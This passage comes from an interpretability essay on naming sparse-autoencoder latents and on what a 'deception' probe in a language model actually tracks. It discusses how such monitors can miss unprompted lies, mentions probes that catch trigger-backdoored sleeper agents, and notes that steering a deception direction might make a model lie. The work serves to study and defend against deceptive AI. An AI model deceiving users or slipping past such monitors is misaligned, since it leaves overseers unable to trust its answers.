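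These results are old and concern neurons in an early model, and later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token. These neurons should behave more consistently across contexts. It also uses the Pile, a corpus made from many smaller datasets, and finds that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those datasets. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the paper acknowledges that even with a varied corpus, a neuron's strongest activations could still come from only one kind of text.

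Some of these errors come from looking only at the strongest activations, so including weaker ones would help. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions also vary with the prompt and the model that writes them, and that they are often too broad. They ask whether describing models favour simple concepts, such as names of cities, over relations such as subject–verb agreement. If they do, a set of descriptions that includes no grammatical relations would be weak evidence that the latents don't represent any.

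### Naming causes and naming effects

Describing the texts that activate a latent tells us about its causes. We could also name a latent after its effects on the model's output. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who traced grammatical number through Pythia 70M, combine the two approaches by defining a latent's meaning by its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. They found more latents that are active on plural nouns than latents that affect the verb when altered. All the latents active on plural nouns could be called "plural" based on their examples, but for some of them the name would be misleading if it implied a role in choosing the verb.

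We can describe a latent by what activates it or by how activating it changes the model's output. "Active on plural nouns" can be true when "makes plural verbs more likely" is false, and vice versa, as we saw with tracking and driving. Readers can't tell from a short name like "plural" which claim someone has tested. Feldhus and Kopf report that some studies now score a description by whether it predicts the effect of activating the latent, but that most automated scores still measure only correlation.

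### Names as hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent does little harm if we use it only to suggest a concept. Suppose we want to know why some headlines attract more readers. We train an SAE on headlines, find the latents that predict readership and have a language model describe them. If one description is "surprise", we can then label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether surprising ones attract more readers. This check doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter if the latent missed half the surprising headlines.

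They cite a study in which this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The argument is persuasive for claims about texts. A latent that misses too many cases could make us overlook a concept, but it is unlikely to make us accept a false hypothesis, provided we test the hypothesis on headlines we didn't use to find it.

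Labelling works less well for claims about the model. It can show that surprise in headlines predicts readership, but not that the model has a feature for surprise. Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a model that completed a couplet with "rabbit". An SAE-like method found a "rabbit" latent that was active before the model wrote the second line, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes. Intervening on the model then confirmed this.

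### An argument from rearrangement

The failures so far might disappear with better SAEs, more texts and better descriptions. A more general argument holds that some meanings will remain out of reach for co-activation methods:

1. A co-activation method uses only facts about which items occur together.
2. Texts that arrange the same items differently can share all of these facts.
3. Some of these texts have different meanings.
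4. Therefore, a co-activation method can't settle a meaning that depends on how the items are arranged.

The conclusion follows from the premises for the same reason that we can't recover word order from a sum. But each premise holds in fewer cases than it might seem.

A signature or a co-activation graph uses only facts about co-occurrence. Naming uses slightly more, because the describing model reads whole passages in order. If the narrator is lying to someone else in every passage, the description could include that. But the test used to score the description may not distinguish it from a broader one. Suppose the test has 50 such passages and 50 about sport and the weather. "Deception" and "the narrator is lying" predict the same activity for all 100 texts, so they get the same score. This happens because the test has no passages in which someone lies to the narrator, not because the method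 has discarded word order. Adding such passages would separate the two names.

Whether rearranged texts share the same co-occurrence facts depends on what the items are. "The spy lied to the nurse" and "The nurse lied to the spy" contain the same words, but they would have different signatures if the SAE had separate latents for "spy as liar" and "spy as victim". If a sentence has two liars and two victims, though, these latents don't show who lied to whom. The premise therefore holds for any fixed set of latents that omits some of the relations that matter.

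Arrangement can affect meaning, but many names don't depend on it. A French text is still in French if we rearrange its words, and a text about cooking is usually still about cooking. The argument about arrangement doesn't count against names like these. Missed cases and accidental matches are greater concerns for them.

A different objection comes from distributional semantics, which starts from the hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. If contexts are rich enough, they might fix much of a word's meaning, including the parts that seem to depend on structure. For example, a large corpus would contain many clues about the difference between a liar and a victim, because "liar" tends to appear near "trick" and "confess", and "victim" near "trusted" and "betrayed".

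This is right about a good deal of word meaning, as we saw with the animal direction and the circle of months. It is strongest if "context" means ordered text. The artificial-language experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that models can learn from text to separate two classes of token that co-occur equally often with the same words. But ordered text contains more than the facts in the first premise. Even if a model can learn a distinction from ordered text, we may not be able to recover it from an unordered count of the model's latents.

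We also learn more from rich contexts about words in general than about any particular sentence. Counts from a large corpus may show that spies deceive people more often than nurses do, but if a text says that the nurse deceived the spy, a guess based on those counts about who lied would be wrong. For a concept direction, we often need to know about the particular case, such as whether the model is deceiving the user in a specific conversation.

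### Three readings of a "deception" direction

A direction called "deception" could mark at least three things. The text may be about deception, as in an accurate article on fraud. A character in the text may be deceiving someone. Or the model itself may be deceiving the user. A monitor for dishonest models needs to detect the last, but all three can activate the same direction if the training examples don't separate them.

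Suppose a researcher instructs a model to lie in half the prompts and to answer honestly in the other half, then takes the difference of means. In every lying prompt, the text mentions lying and contains a false statement, and the model is deceiving someone. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each of these three properties, the features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The difference of means is then the sum of the three directions. If we rescale this sum to length one and measure different texts along it, they would have the following scores.

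| Text | Mentions lying | Contains a false statement | Model is deceiving | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies, as instructed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.73 |
| The model lies without any mention of lying | No | Yes | Yes | 1.15 |
| The model accurately quotes a fraudster's false claim | Yes | Yes | No | 1.15 |
| The model makes an honest mistake | No | Yes | No | 0.58 |
| The model answers an ordinary question correctly | No | No | No | 0 |

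The direction perfectly separates the two original groups, as well as new prompts of the same kind. But no threshold separates the unprompted lie from the quotation, so a monitor based on this direction would miss the lie or falsely flag the quotation.

The evidence for existing probes supports narrower names than "deception". *The Geometry of Truth* found directions that separate true statements from false ones, but a model can say something false by mistake, and it can mislead someone with a true but incomplete answer. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to catch sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. A probe could usefully flag such a model even if the probe responded to the trigger, or to the planned misbehaviour, rather than to any intention to deceive. Its success would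 support the claim that it detects this kind of misbehaviour, but calling it a deception probe would require evidence from cases where deception occurs without this misbehaviour, or the reverse.

### Whose emotion a direction tracks

Emotions raise the same question, because a text can mention fear, describe a frightened person or come from a frightened speaker. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions in which activations for emotionally neutral text varied most, because variation unrelated to emotion had affected the results.

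The resulting directions responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user said they felt great and had just taken Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" direction in later layers, even though the user sounded happy. Similarly, early layers responded to an emotion word after both "feeling" and "not feeling", but in later layers the activity almost disappeared after "not feeling".

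To test whose emotion the directions track, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the model's response, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. Activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model replies. Activations during the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

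The same directions can therefore be active for the user's emotion at one token and for the Assistant's at another. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than the lasting state of any one character. The name "afraid" doesn't specify whose fear it is, and we can't always tell from whose turn it is. In the Tylenol example, "terrified" was active during the user's message, although the user wasn't afraid.

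The model also seems to connect emotions with the right people. Each of 16 prompts described two people with different emotions, then mentioned both people again in the next sentence. When a word such as "her" referred back to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became active in later layers, while the other direction's activity stayed low. Recording activity at each mention shows who had which emotion, whereas an overall count of active directions would show only that both emotions were present.

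Sofroniew and colleagues also used dialogues in which they could vary two speakers' emotions independently. They report that the model has distinct representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. This is good evidence that a direction can be specific to a role in the conversation. But "present speaker" doesn't mean "Assistant", because the user is the present speaker during the user's turn.

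Sofroniew and colleagues had less success finding a direction for an emotion that a speaker has but doesn't show. They trained a logistic regression probe on artificial dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, even its strongest activations were weak, and they occurred in passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. A probe for hidden deception could easily fail in the same way, so a high score on new examples from the same source is not enough to show that it detects hidden deception.

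### Tests that would separate the readings

For each interpretation of a "deception" direction, we can choose texts that fit it but not the others, and predict how steering along the direction should change the model's output.

| Reading | Direction should be active | Direction should be inactive | Expected effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about deception | An accurate article on fraud | A lie that never mentions deception | More discussion of deception, with honest answers |
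| A character is deceiving someone | A story in which the spy lies to the nurse | The same story, but the spy tells the truth | Characters lie more often in the stories the model writes |
| The model is deceiving the user | A deliberately false answer | An honest mistake, or an accurate report of someone else's lie | Misleading answers to questions the model can answer correctly |

Testing whether a direction represents the character who is deceiving also requires swapping the roles. In one story the spy lies to the nurse, and in the other the nurse lies to the spy. A direction for deception in general should be equally active in both stories. If the direction marks the liar, its activity should shift from mentions of the spy to mentions of the nurse. The researcher should therefore measure activity at each mention, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions.

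To separate deception from mistakes, a researcher can ask the model the same question with and without an incentive to deceive. If it consistently answers correctly without the incentive but falsely with it, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The topic, wording and instructions should be as similar as possible in the two settings. The study should also include true answers that mislead, because otherwise the direction may only track false statements.

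Steering can test the predicted effects, but it matters which tokens we steer. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and added emotion directions to the tokens describing some of them. The "blissful" direction made the model more likely to choose those activities, and the "hostile" direction made it less likely. The directions therefore influence the model's stated preferences, but this result doesn't show whether the added emotion belonged to the Assistant or to the activity. Similarly, adding a deception direction to a user's message might make the model suspect the user of lying, while adding it to the Assistant's reply might make the model lie.

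The line between a deceiving character and a deceiving model may also be less clear than the table suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the Assistant as a character that the model writes, somewhat as an author does. A model might therefore use the same direction when it writes dialogue for a lying spy and when it lies to a user as the Assistant. If so, "the present speaker is lying" would be a better name for the direction than "the model is deceiving". A monitor could still use the direction, but only on what the Assistant says on its own behalf, not on dialogue it writes for fictional characters.
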